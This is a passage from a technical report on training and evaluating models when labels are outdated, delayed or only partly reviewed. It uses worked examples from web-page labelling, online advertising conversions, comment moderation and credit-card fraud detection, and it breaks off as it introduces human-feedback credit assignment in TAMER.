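A milder option multiplies each label's loss by a weight that falls with age, such as (1/2)^(age/H), where H is the half-life. With a half-life of one year, a three-year-old label counts one eighth as much as a new one. This would change nothing in the page example, where all the labels are the same age and so get the same weight. When ages are mixed, a stale label still pushes the model toward the wrong answer, but less strongly. Weighting helps when newer, more accurate labels can outweigh the old ones, and the only fresh review it needs is a recent set for choosing the half-life.

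*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives weights for past data that balance the risk that old data no longer resembles the future against the risk that recent data alone contains too few examples. Equal weighting, using only recent data and exponential decay are special cases. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to classify people in school yearbook photographs from before 1970 as male or female, then tested them on later photographs. Refitting the final layer with the new weights raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 80.9% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose for ten of the eleven training methods, but the results varied considerably between runs, and some of the gain may have come from the refitting itself. In a second test, on stock-market volatility, the weights beat equal weighting and using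 only the last ten weeks, but did no better than exponential decay.

One half-life may not suit every item. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, trained a second network to choose how quickly each example should lose weight. They tested it on 39 million photographs, with the task of identifying the region where each was taken. In the fifth year after training, their method's accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 41.0% for equal weights. Exponential decay with a single rate fell between the two.

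Both experiments concern drift rather than stale labels. A photograph taken in Peru in 2006 still has the correct label, even if newer photographs of Peru look different. For web pages, a label's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still correct, because "defective" labels go out of date much faster than "sound" ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the developer wants only an accurate figure for the whole collection, there is no need to correct every label. Prediction-powered inference combines predictions for many items with human verdicts on a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ:

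estimate = λ × (average prediction for unreviewed items) + average of (fresh verdict − λ × prediction) for reviewed items.

The second average measures the predictions' error and removes it. If the fresh sample is random and λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are biased. Uneven repairs, which made the transition matrix inaccurate, therefore do not bias the estimate of the overall rate.

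The old labels can serve as crude predictions, with 1 for "defective" and 0 for "sound". Suppose reviewers check 400 pages drawn at random from the whole collection. With λ = 1, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is worse than the 1.17 from ignoring the old labels. With the best value, λ = 0.38, the standard error is about 1.0 points, the same as from sampling the two groups in proportion to their size. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically from the data.

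Better predictions reduce the number of fresh reviews needed. If a model's predictions from the present text had a correlation of 0.8 with the fresh verdicts, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), a related method needed 129 to 185 human labels to match the precision of the classical method with about 300.

The developer should measure a model's error on fresh labels that were not used to train it. A model that has memorised the 400 verdicts it was trained on will appear to make no errors on them, so the correction will be zero. The usual solution is to train on half of the fresh labels and measure the error on the other half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the labels more efficiently, and its intervals were narrower and more stable than those obtained by splitting the labels in half.

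## What does it mean when no verdict has arrived yet?

The corrections for outdated labels start from an old label, but a pending item has no label, only a record of how long it has been pending. Often only one kind of outcome leaves a record. There is a record when a shopper buys something after clicking an advertisement or a reader reports a comment, but nobody sends a notice that they will never buy or never complain. Gigli and Stella (2024) note that in online marketing, positive feedback arrives after a delay and negative feedback never arrives.

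Most methods for handling missing verdicts come from advertising. An advertiser often pays only if a click leads to a purchase or some other agreed action, known as a conversion, so the company that places the advertisements has to estimate the chance of a conversion for each click. As with a missing verdict, the lack of a conversion can mean "no" or "not yet".

The simplest approach treats a missing verdict as a negative one. This produces fake negatives, which are pending items that enter the training data as negatives but later turn out to be positive. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) describes an extreme case. No user has engaged with an ad when it is first served, so labelling it negative straight away turns every later engagement into a fake negative. Fake negatives are most common among the newest items, which are also the ones a developer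 most needs when there is drift.

### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

Chapelle (2014) reports in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* that conversions can come up to a month late. He therefore fitted two models together, one for whether a conversion ever happens and one for how long it takes. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) set out the mathematics in *Display advertising*.

Let p(x) be the probability that an item with features x ever has the event. If it does, suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that the mean delay is 1/λ. The data then contain two kinds of record:

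- An event after a delay of d days. Its contribution is the probability of an event times the density of that delay, p(x) λ exp(−λd).
- An item of age e with no event so far. Either the event will never happen, with probability 1 − p(x), or it will happen after age e, with probability p(x) exp(−λe). The contribution is the sum, 1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λe).

Training looks for the p and λ that make the product of all these contributions as large as possible. Both can depend on the item's features, so the model can learn that people take longer to buy a sofa than a phone case. Dividing the "later" part of the second contribution by the whole gives the chance that a silent item will still have the event:

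p(x) exp(−λe) / [1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λe)].

Suppose 10,000 items are all 5 days old, the event rate is 10% and the mean delay is 10 days. Of the 1,000 events that will eventually arrive, 393 have arrived so far. Counting the other 9,607 items as negative gives an event rate of 3.9%, but 607 of them (6.3%) will have the event later.

| Age of the items | Rate if silence counts as negative | Chance that a silent item has the event later |
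|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 days | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 days | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 30 days | 9.5% | 0.6% |

The model counts a missing verdict as evidence of a negative, weak at first and stronger as the item ages. After 5 days without a verdict, the chance of an event has fallen from 10% to 6.3%, or 37% of the way to zero. In training, such an item also lowers the model's estimate 37% as strongly as a known negative would. An item that arrived a minute ago has almost no effect, and one that has gone 30 days without a verdict counts almost fully as a negative.

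### A low rate or a long delay?

The example assumed that the developer knew the mean delay, but the developer can't determine it from a short record. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rate within a short window as the rate within a long window times the share of the long window's events that arrive within the short one. A rate of 3.9% after 5 days fits equally well with an eventual rate of 5% and a mean delay of 3 days, 10% and 10 days, or 20% and 23 days.

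The dates of the events that have arrived help a little in telling the two explanations apart. In the first 5 days, the average delay among observed events would be 2.29 days if the true mean is 10 days, and 2.41 days if it is 23. With 393 events, the standard error of that average is about 0.07 days, so the two predicted averages are only 1.6 standard errors apart, even though one explanation implies twice as many events in total. Even this small difference depends on the assumption that delays are exponential. If the developer doesn't know the shape of the delays, 5 days of data contain no information about what happens on day 20.

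Safari and colleagues found this weakness in practice. They fitted the model at successive dates, using two months of clicks from Criteo, an advertising company. In the first two weeks the fitting procedure often failed to converge, and the predictions were poor even after they excluded the failed fits. In simulations where the delays really were exponential, the model did better than every practical alternative at moderate settings but did badly when delays were long and events rare.

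Real delays often don't follow an exponential distribution. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) report in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time.

A developer can learn the delays from older items and apply them to new ones, but the purchases that arrive today are a biased sample of delays. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day of the click and the other half a week later. If the number of clicks doubles today, two thirds of today's purchases will be same-day ones, although buyers are no faster than before. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each delay by the number of purchases they expect from that day's clicks. In a live test on the video app Kwai, their method raised advertising revenue by 1.9% and conversions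 by 2.1%.

### Waiting for a fixed window

A developer can wait for verdicts instead of modelling the delay. With a 30-day window, training uses only items at least 30 days old and counts those still without a verdict as negative. In the invented case this gives a rate of 9.5%, close to the true 10%, but the newest training item is a month old. In *Personalized Interpolation*, a study from Meta, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that waiting even seven days for complete labels may leave a model obsolete by the time it is ready.

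*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that fresh labels can matter more than complete ones. On click data from the shopping app Taobao, a model updated once a day with complete labels predicted purchases with an AUROC of 0.738. A simple model updated about every 15 minutes, with incomplete labels that were corrected as purchases came in, reached 0.744. The models also differed in how often they were updated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting for complete labels.

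Splitting the window reduces that cost. In the invented case, 3.9% of items have the event in the first 5 days, and 5.8% of those still silent at that point have it between day 5 and day 30. The chance of an event within 30 days is then

1 − (1 − 0.039)(1 − 0.058) = 9.5%.

The first number needs labels only 5 days old, so a developer can keep it current and wait 30 days only for the second. In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) train a network this way, with a separate output for each window, and report that it matched an established reweighting method. One of their rules may bias the estimates upward, because it adds a purchase to the training data as soon as it happens but adds a non-purchase only after the window closes. The newest clicks in the training data are therefore all ones that led to a purchase.

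### Reweighting the silent items

Reweighting lets the developer train on new items almost immediately. In the version that Luo and colleagues derive, an item enters the training data as a negative if the event has not happened by the end of a short observation window. If the event happens later, the item enters again as a positive, and the negative record stays.

With a 5-day window, the 10,000 invented items eventually produce 10,607 records, of which 1,000 are positive and 9,607 negative. The rate in these data is 9.4%, so adding the late positives has already removed most of the error. To remove the rest, the developer gives each negative record a weight equal to the chance that it is a true negative, which is 93.7% here. The 9,607 negatives then count as 9,000, and the rate is exactly 10%. (The full formula also multiplies every weight by 1.06, the ratio of records to items, which leaves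 this rate unchanged.)

The weights depend on p(x), which is what the model is supposed to learn, so the training program uses the model's current estimate. Luo and colleagues estimate the chance of a late event with a second model fitted to past data. If delays have become longer since that data was collected, the weights will be wrong.

Twitter compared several of these methods on live traffic, with the result for ordinary training set to 100.

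| Training method | Revenue per thousand requests | Engagement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 100 | 100 |
| Chapelle's model | 137 | 119 |
| Reweighted fake negatives | 155 | 123 |
| Calibrated output | 154 | 123 |

The last method trains on the unweighted records and corrects the predicted probability afterwards. If every item is entered immediately as a negative, and entered again as a positive if an event occurs, a true rate of p appears as p/(1 + p). A developer can invert that formula to recover p.

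The gains are unusually large, perhaps because the baseline was so poor. In offline tests, the reweighted model ranked advertisements only slightly better than the ordinary one (the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.593 against 0.587), so the main improvement was probably more accurate probabilities. That matters a great deal to a company that uses the probabilities to decide how much showing an advertisement is worth, but a reviewer who only needs a sorted list would gain less.

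### Correcting labels when the event arrives

A developer can also train on silence as negative and repair the model when an event proves a label wrong. Retraining from scratch does this exactly but takes a long time. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate the result of retraining instead. An influence function approximates how a model's fitted parameters would change if one training example had a slightly different weight. Replacing a wrong label amounts to removing the old example and adding a corrected one, so the approximate change in the parameters is

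H⁻¹ × (1/n) × sum of (gradient with the old label − gradient with the new label).

The sum covers the items whose labels changed, n is the number of training items, and each gradient measures how the loss on one item changes with small changes in the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the fitted model. For a big network, H is far too large to invert, so the researchers instead solve an equivalent minimisation problem with ordinary training software.

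They tested the method on 4.0 million Criteo clicks, 22% of which led to a conversion, and on 8.5 million Taobao interactions, 1% of which did. The table gives the Criteo results for a standard neural network, with ten days between the end of training and the test.

| Method | AUROC | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as negative | 0.8353 | 0.4187 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.8355 | 0.4152 |
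| Reweighting | 0.8369 | 0.4020 |
| Influence-function correction | 0.8411 | 0.3958 |
| Full retraining | 0.8419 | 0.3930 |

The correction achieved most of the benefit of retraining and took 14.8 seconds, compared with about 22 minutes for the original training. On the Taobao data, its AUROC was 0.28% higher than the best competing method's.

The correction outperformed Chapelle's model and reweighting partly because it had more information. It used the purchases that arrived during the ten days before the test, while the other two methods appear to have had only the earlier data and had to guess which items without a purchase would later get one. The experiment therefore shows that late labels are worth using and that a developer can use them with little extra work, but it is weaker evidence about which method best handles items that have no label yet.

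Correcting labels as verdicts arrive does not fix the labels of items still waiting for a verdict. In the invented case, another 239 events arrive between day 5 and day 10, and correcting their labels raises the estimated rate from 3.9% to 6.3%. The remaining 368 fake negatives stay in the data, as they would after full retraining. A developer who wants an accurate rate on day 10 still has to model the delay or reweight the items without verdicts.

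### When a purchase is later returned

All the methods so far assume that an event is final. Chapelle's model, as Safari and colleagues note, assumes that a converted click can never become unconverted. Refunds violate this assumption, so Luo and colleagues predict the net conversion rate, the chance that a click leads to a purchase the buyer keeps.

Purchases that haven't happened yet make the estimated net purchase rate too low, and refunds that haven't happened yet make it too high. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 clicks lead to a purchase and buyers return 200 of them, so the true net rate is 8%. Once all the purchases but only 50 of the refunds have arrived, the apparent rate is 9.5%. If the developer waits for purchases but not for refunds, the estimate rises past 8% and falls back only as the remaining refunds arrive.

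Luo and colleagues built a public dataset of 41.0 million Taobao clicks over 25 days, with 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. They deliberately included more users with high refund rates, so the data don't show how often Taobao's customers return things. In their tests, it was better to predict the purchase and the refund separately and combine them as

P(purchase) × [1 − P(refund, given a purchase)].

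With a simple training method, predicting the net rate directly gave probabilities 24% too high on average. Predicting the two stages separately reduced the excess to 4%.

The full method gives each stage its own observation window and its own weights, shares part of the network between the stages, and trains the model to rank quick purchases above likely non-purchases. Its AUROC for net conversions was 0.7588, compared with 0.7552 for the best of eight earlier methods and 0.7643 for a model trained with every label known. The new method closed 81% of the AUROC gap between a model that never updates and the model trained with every label known, while the best earlier method closed 69%.

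Little of that gain came from handling late refunds. The AUROC was 0.7546 without the refund window and its weights, the shared layers or the ranking step. The refund window and weights together added 0.0009, sharing layers 0.0024 and the ranking step 0.0009. A long refund window could be worse than none. The main experiment counted only refunds within three days of the purchase, although some come weeks later, according to the paper. The method still outperformed one earlier method when the researchers extended the limit to seven days.

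### Silence in a review queue

The advertising methods apply most directly to reviews in which only one verdict leaves a record, such as user complaints or flags for abuse. But p(x) is then the probability that somebody will ever complain, which may be well below the probability of a fault. Elapsed time is also a poor guide to what silence means for such items, because a comment that nobody has read can't receive a complaint, whereas everyone who clicks an advertisement has a chance to buy. A week without complaints is better evidence that a comment is harmless if it has had 10,000 views than if it has had three, so it may make more sense to measure an item's age in views.

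In many review queues, both verdicts arrive late. A moderator eventually marks a comment "abusive" or "acceptable", just as a fraud investigation can end either way. Let p be the share of abusive comments, S₁ the share of abusive comments still pending at a given age, and S₀ the same share for acceptable ones. The chance that a pending comment is abusive is

p S₁ / [p S₁ + (1 − p) S₀].

If the two kinds of verdict take equally long, S₁ and S₀ cancel and the answer is p, so the lack of a verdict carries no information. In Chapelle's model, a "no" never arrives, so S₀ is always 1 and the lack of a verdict always lowers the chance of an event. The table shows an invented queue after 5 days, in which 10% of comments are abusive and delays are exponentially distributed.

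| Mean delay of verdicts | Abusive share of verdicts so far | Chance that a pending comment is abusive | Rate if pending counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days for both | 10% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 2 days for "abusive", 10 for "acceptable" | 21% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 days for "abusive", 2 for "acceptable" | 4.5% | 45% | 3.9% |

In the first row, the developer can leave pending comments out. The second row might describe moderators who remove obvious abuse at once, and there counting a missing verdict as "acceptable" is nearly right. In the third row, where a removal needs a second opinion, almost half the pending comments are abusive, and Chapelle's model would move the estimate for them in the wrong direction.

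Delays vary with outcomes in the Taobao data. Users who buy more often also buy sooner after a click, and those who return more also ask for refunds sooner. However, these differences matter here only if they remain among cases with the same features. If moderators review comments in order of a suspicion score, abusive comments will get faster verdicts overall, but among comments with the same score, the wait may be unrelated to the verdict. In that case, a model that already uses the score as a feature would learn nothing more from the fact that a verdict hasn't arrived.

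Unlike an advertiser, the owner of such a queue can measure both delays directly, by taking a batch of comments old enough for every verdict to have arrived and comparing the waiting times for the two kinds of verdict at each score level. The result holds only while the queue works the same way. If half the moderators are on holiday, for example, comments stay pending because nobody has opened them. Recording when a moderator first opens each comment would separate those comments from the ones a moderator has read but not yet decided, where a long wait may well be a sign of a difficult case.

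## How can a detector keep up when verdicts are late and only some cases are reviewed?

A bank cannot investigate every card payment. Its investigators check perhaps a hundred cards a day and reach verdicts quickly. For almost all other payments, the bank has to wait, often for weeks, to see whether a customer complains, and fraudsters change their methods in the meantime. The only recent labels come from the investigators, and those labels mostly cover cards that the bank's model scored as suspicious.

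### Where the labels come from

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, based their account of such a system on the one their industrial partner uses. A payment gets its label as follows:

1. Automatic checks and simple rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent. The bank authorises the rest.
2. Expert rules and a trained model score each authorised payment, using features such as the customer's average spending and the location of the last purchase.
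3. Investigators call the owners of the riskiest cards and record each payment as "genuine" or "fraudulent". They usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one alert can produce several labels.
4. Some customers find a payment they did not make and dispute it. How soon depends on how often they read their statements and how long the paperwork takes.
5. After a fixed period, such as a month, any payment that nobody has disputed enters the training data as genuine.

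Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, point out that card issuers set a deadline for disputes, which limits the wait for a verdict. But a fraud that neither the investigators nor the customer noticed stays in the data as "genuine" permanently.

### Two classifiers instead of one

The obvious way to use both kinds of label is to put them in one training set. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained two random forests instead, one on the investigators' recent verdicts (the feedback) and one on the older, delayed labels. They scored each new payment by a weighted sum:

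score = α × P(fraud, by the feedback classifier) + (1 − α) × P(fraud, by the delayed classifier).

The feedback is fresh and contains many frauds, but it gives little information about ordinary payments. The delayed labels cover ordinary payments but may be out of date. With α set to 0.5, only a payment that scores high on both classifiers is likely to reach the top of the list.

The researchers tested the design on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders from 2013 and 2014–2015, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the simulation, investigators checked 100 cards a day and all the other labels arrived seven days late. The feedback classifier learned from the last 15 days of verdicts, and the delayed classifier from eight days of older labels. The table gives the results for 2014–2015.

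| Training labels | Alerted payments that were fraudulent | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, equal weights | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| All payments of the last 7 days, labelled at once | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Both sources pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

The two classifiers together found 37 fraudulent cards among every 100 checked, while the pooled model found 25. The pooled model also did worse on the 2013 data. Its training set covered the same 15 days and included investigators' verdicts, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that the delayed labels outnumber the feedback. The 2014–2015 data contain roughly 180,000 payments a day, while the feedback covers only the payments on 100 checked cards.

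The way the forests were trained probably made this worse. To balance the classes, each tree trained on all the frauds but only a random sample of the genuine payments. False alarms are the genuine payments that look most like fraud, so they are the most useful for telling the two apart, but a tree would rarely draw one from the pooled set.

A second comparison better isolates the effect of weighting the feedback. The researchers built an ensemble of nine classifiers, one for the feedback and one for each of the eight days of delayed labels. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent rose from 26% when all nine counted equally to 39% when the feedback classifier counted for half.

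The third row of the table shows an ideal model, which no bank could have because it would require investigators to label every payment correctly on the same day. It had the best overall ranking, as measured by AUROC, but picked worse alerts than the feedback classifier. Most of the genuine payments that count toward the AUROC would never arouse suspicion, while investigators see only the top of the list. The feedback classifier trains on suspicious payments, so it is better at ordering them. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the ideal model had seven days of data and the feedback classifier had 15.

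Adjusting α each day based on each classifier's performance the day before did not improve on equal weights. Choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight gave an average weight of 0.52 and only a minimal improvement.

### Was the delay long enough?

Seven days is a short delay. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender must wait for the loan to mature. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested a 15-day delay with 30 days of feedback. The two classifiers together then reached 38% of checked cards, slightly more than before, so the extra feedback made up for the longer wait. It is unclear whether it would still do so with a 90-day delay, when the delayed classifier would have no data from the last three months.

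The 15-day test also shows that late labels may add little on their own. In 2014–2015, a model trained only once, on delayed labels, reached 23%, against 24% for a model retrained every day on labels 15 days old. (According to one passage in the paper, the model without updates did better, but the results table shows the reverse.) In 2013 the gap was wider, at 20% against 24%.

To test sudden drift, the researchers joined payments from two non-consecutive months. Card precision fell by 7.7% from the first month to the second with the two-classifier design, and by 12.5% with delayed labels only. Recent feedback therefore helped the system adapt, but only partly.

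### The model chooses its own training data

Investigators check the cards that the model ranks highest, and their verdicts train the next model. Suppose fraudsters begin to test stolen cards with €3 purchases at online bookshops, and the current model scores these purchases as safe. Investigators don't check them, so the feedback contains no examples of them, and tomorrow's feedback classifier will score them as safe too. The scheme can continue until customers dispute the payments and the delayed classifier detects it.

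Statisticians have a standard correction for samples like this. Let r(x) be the probability that investigators review a payment with features x, and divide the loss on each reviewed payment by r(x). A payment then contributes its loss ℓ divided by r(x) with probability r(x), and otherwise contributes nothing. Its expected contribution is

r(x) × ℓ / r(x) = ℓ,

which is what it would have contributed if investigators had reviewed everything. A kind of payment with a 1% chance of review counts a hundredfold when a review does take place, so it represents the 99 that nobody reviewed. The correction also assumes that, among payments with the same features, the chance of review does not depend on whether the payment is fraudulent.

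The argument fails if r(x), the chance of review, is zero, because such a payment never enters the sample and no weight can restore it. A bank that always checks the 100 riskiest cards has this problem every day. The chance of review is 1 for those cards and 0 for the rest, so weighting the reviewed cards by 1/r(x) leaves the sample unchanged.

Suppose a detector gives high scores to 100 of a day's 10,000 payments, including 40 frauds, and low scores to the other 9,900, including 20 frauds. If investigators review only the high-scoring payments, they find 40 frauds, and weighting can't reveal the other 20. If they also review 99 randomly chosen low-scoring payments and give each a weight of 100, they find an average of 0.2 frauds among these, which count as 20. The estimated total is then correct on average, at 60, but far off on any one day. On about 82% of days the random reviews find no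 fraud and the estimate is 40, and on most other days they find one and the estimate is 140.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried weighting on the feedback classifier, and it made the alerts worse. With weighting, the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent fell from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data and from 73% to 68% in the 2014–2015 data. They blame the fact that the payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be reviewed. Those payments therefore get the lowest weights, so the classifier learns least from the cases it most needs to rank. Ranking across all payments also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.87 to 0.85. Part of the loss may come from the software, since the weighted version used a different type of random forest.

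The same weighting did help when the researchers drew the training payments at random from those above €500, so that selection depended on the amount and not on the fraud score. Payments below €500 still had no chance of selection, so the weights made the sample less misleading but can't have made it representative of all payments.

### What does a small random quota buy?

A bank could give every payment some chance of review by using a few checks a day on randomly chosen cases, but investigators would miss the fraud they would otherwise have found with those checks. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, scored 2.4 million cards over 15 days. The fraud rate was 61.9% among cards scoring above 0.99, 0.35% among those scoring near 0.5, where the model was least certain, and 0.13% among all cards. If investigators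 move checks from the highest-scoring cards to random or uncertain ones, almost all of those checks will therefore find genuine customers.

Carcillo and colleagues also tested quotas on 12 million payments over 60 days, with 100 checks a day. Using five of the 100 checks on random payments produced significantly worse detection than checking only the riskiest. The test may undervalue the quota, because 60 days gives new kinds of fraud little time to appear. The researchers cite earlier work which found that random sampling handles drift better when it occurs far from the model's decision boundary, where other methods rarely select cases.

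A method that needed no extra reviews worked better. Each day, the researchers took 1,000 random payments that nobody had reviewed and added them to the training data as "genuine". Since about 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, about two of each day's labels would be wrong. Precision among the top 100 alerts rose by 5.84%. The added payments gave the model examples of ordinary spending, which the investigators' verdicts did not provide. The gain would probably be smaller in a system that already has a classifier trained on delayed labels, because those labels serve the same purpose.

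A bank would also learn very little about the fraud it misses from five random checks a day. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, it would find about one fraud every hundred days. It would need about 5,000 checks, or nearly three years of checking, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled. Customer disputes would show the change much sooner.

Random selection is more useful when a case would otherwise never get a label. When a bank or shop blocks a payment automatically, there is no charge to dispute, so nobody learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Tax and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com describe a common remedy, which is to approve a certain percentage of all transactions whatever the model predicts. Suppose a shop blocks 1,000 suspicious payments a month and lets another 20, or about 2%, go through at random. If 12 of those 20 turn out to be fraudulent, the shop can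 estimate that 60% of its blocked payments were fraudulent and 40% came from real customers. With only 20 cases, the true share of frauds could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

This control group costs money because the shop knowingly lets some fraud through. Tax and colleagues suggest approving more of the payments where a mistake would be cheap or where the model is uncertain. A shop could, for example, approve suspicious €10 orders more often than suspicious €1,000 orders. Weighting can correct for these unequal approval rates as long as the shop records each order's chance of approval and never sets it to zero.

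### Learning from items that have no labels yet

A bank has the features of today's payments long before their labels, so it would help if a model could learn from the features alone. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* tested this idea on images. Unlike in fraud, every label in the study arrived, and always after the same delay.

At each step, the model classified a new batch of images, usually 128, and then received the labels for a batch from 10, 50 or 100 steps earlier. The baseline ignored unlabelled images and trained on the newest labelled batch and random older examples stored in memory.

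On 39 million photographs labelled by location, accuracy fell from 20.2% without delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of the loss had already occurred at 10 steps, when the model was only 1,280 photographs behind. The study cites the explanation that images of the same class arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by repeating recent ones, and even a short delay removes that advantage. The world can hardly change enough over so few photographs to explain the loss. Fraud also comes in bursts when someone attacks many cards in the same way, so a label that arrives within hours could be far more useful than one that arrives the next week.

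Extra computing power recovered only part of the loss. More training steps on the same old labels fit the model more closely to past cases.

The researchers then tried three kinds of existing methods that use unlabelled images, 12 methods in all. Pseudo-labelling trains the model on its own predictions as labels. Self-supervised learning trains it on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising two altered copies of one image. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to each new batch, typically to make its predictions more confident. With the same amount of computation, none of the methods beat the baseline on the three larger collections. Training on an unlabelled image uses computation that could have gone to a labelled one, and the labelled image improved the model more even though it was old. The only gains were about two percentage points on the smallest collection, a set of school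 yearbook portraits labelled male or female.

The study's own method uses new images only to decide which old ones to study again:

1. The model predicts a class for each new, unlabelled image.
2. The program finds the images in memory whose true label is that class.
3. It picks among them at random, favouring those whose internal features most resemble the new image's.
4. The model trains on these old images and their true labels, in place of the newest labelled batch.

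The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to the delay this recovered.

| Images | Points lost to a 10-step delay | Share recovered, 10 steps | Share recovered, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs by location | 4.5 | 33% | 16% |
| Landmarks | 7.8 | 100% | 87% |
| Satellite images | 2.5 | 140% | 45% |
| Yearbook portraits | 5.0 | 1% | 0% |

A figure above 100% means that the method beat the baseline even when the baseline had no delay. Some of the gain therefore does not come from resemblance. On the landmark images, replacing the newest labelled batch with random old examples also raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the baseline was overfitting to its latest batch.

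The method failed on the yearbook portraits, where a delay of 100 steps lowered its score by 34 points. The study attributes the failure to the small collection and to how hard the task is without knowing how fashions changed. The method's reliance on the model's own guesses may also have contributed. Men's appearance changed in the 1970s, and if a model trained on earlier portraits mistakes a long-haired man for a woman, the program will fetch old portraits of women and train on those, which does nothing to correct the mistake. Replay helps when new items resemble old ones with the same label. A new fraud scheme that imitates ordinary purchases would present the same difficulty, though the study did not test fraud data.

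### What can a bank notice before the labels arrive?

Drift can change the items, the relation between their features and their labels, or both. In symbols, the joint distribution is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

and without labels a bank can observe only P(x). Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, state the consequence: a monitor without labels can detect drift only if it involves a change in the features. Tracking the model's scores does not get around this, because the scores are calculated from the features. If the distribution of the features stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them.

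Suppose a shop sells 1,000 gift cards a day for €50 each, and 10 of the purchases are fraudulent. The next month there are still 1,000 purchases a day with the same features, but 100 are fraudulent because fraudsters have replaced some genuine buyers. Fraud has increased tenfold, but no monitor of features or scores would detect it. If the fraudsters had instead bought 90 additional gift cards a day, daily sales would have risen to 1,090 and a monitor might have detected the change.

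Solozobov checked this limit on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. Adding random noise to features such as income changed the monitors' readings, but reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans, with the features left alone, did not. The monitors never use the outcomes, so this result was guaranteed, and Solozobov presents it only as a check on his software.

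Solozobov's results for the unaltered data are more informative because they show the opposite problem. The monitor for changes in the features was above its alarm threshold in every year from 2009 to 2018, and from 2012 all four monitors were. Borrowers and lending standards had changed a great deal. Adding noise changed the combined alarm level only in 2011. The noise was weaker in 2009 and 2010 and set off no further monitors, and from 2012 there were none left to set off. A lender who relied on the alarms would have known that the borrowers were different, but not whether the model had become worse at predicting who would default. Solozobov used one model for the whole period, which is a harsher test than normal practice, where a lender would replace the model and reset the comparison.

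Tax and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in online shops. A redesigned payment page can change the features of every purchase overnight even when fraud hasn't changed, while fraudsters tend to shift their methods gradually. They list distinguishing these two kinds of change as an open problem.

Solozobov recommends regular audits with fresh labels to cover what the monitors miss. In card fraud, investigators' verdicts are the earliest labels available, so a fall in precision, the share of alerts that prove fraudulent, could be a sign that the model is out of date, but precision also falls when there is less fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw low precision from every model in October 2014, the month with the fewest fraudulent cards, and a peak in February 2015, the month with the most. They therefore also divide each day's precision by the highest precision possible that day. If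 investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones, precision is 40% and the highest possible is 50%, so the adjusted score is 80%. The bank can calculate this score only after the disputes have come in, because until then it doesn't know how many cards were fraudulent.

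## How is a late reward credited to the right action?

When a customer disputes a payment after six weeks, the bank knows which payment the dispute concerns. But when a person trains a robot by pressing a "good" button, the press doesn't identify a particular action. If the robot acts several times a second, it has moved on before the trainer can react, so the learning program has to work out which action the trainer meant. Developers of language models have records showing which answer a late verdict belongs to, but the model has changed since it wrote that answer.

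### Spreading a button press over the last second

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a human trainer watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer will respond to action a in situation s, then takes the action with the highest prediction, using no other reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may depend on any earlier action. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects and responds soon after it, so a key press can be treated as a label for recent behaviour and Ĥ can be fitted by supervised learning.

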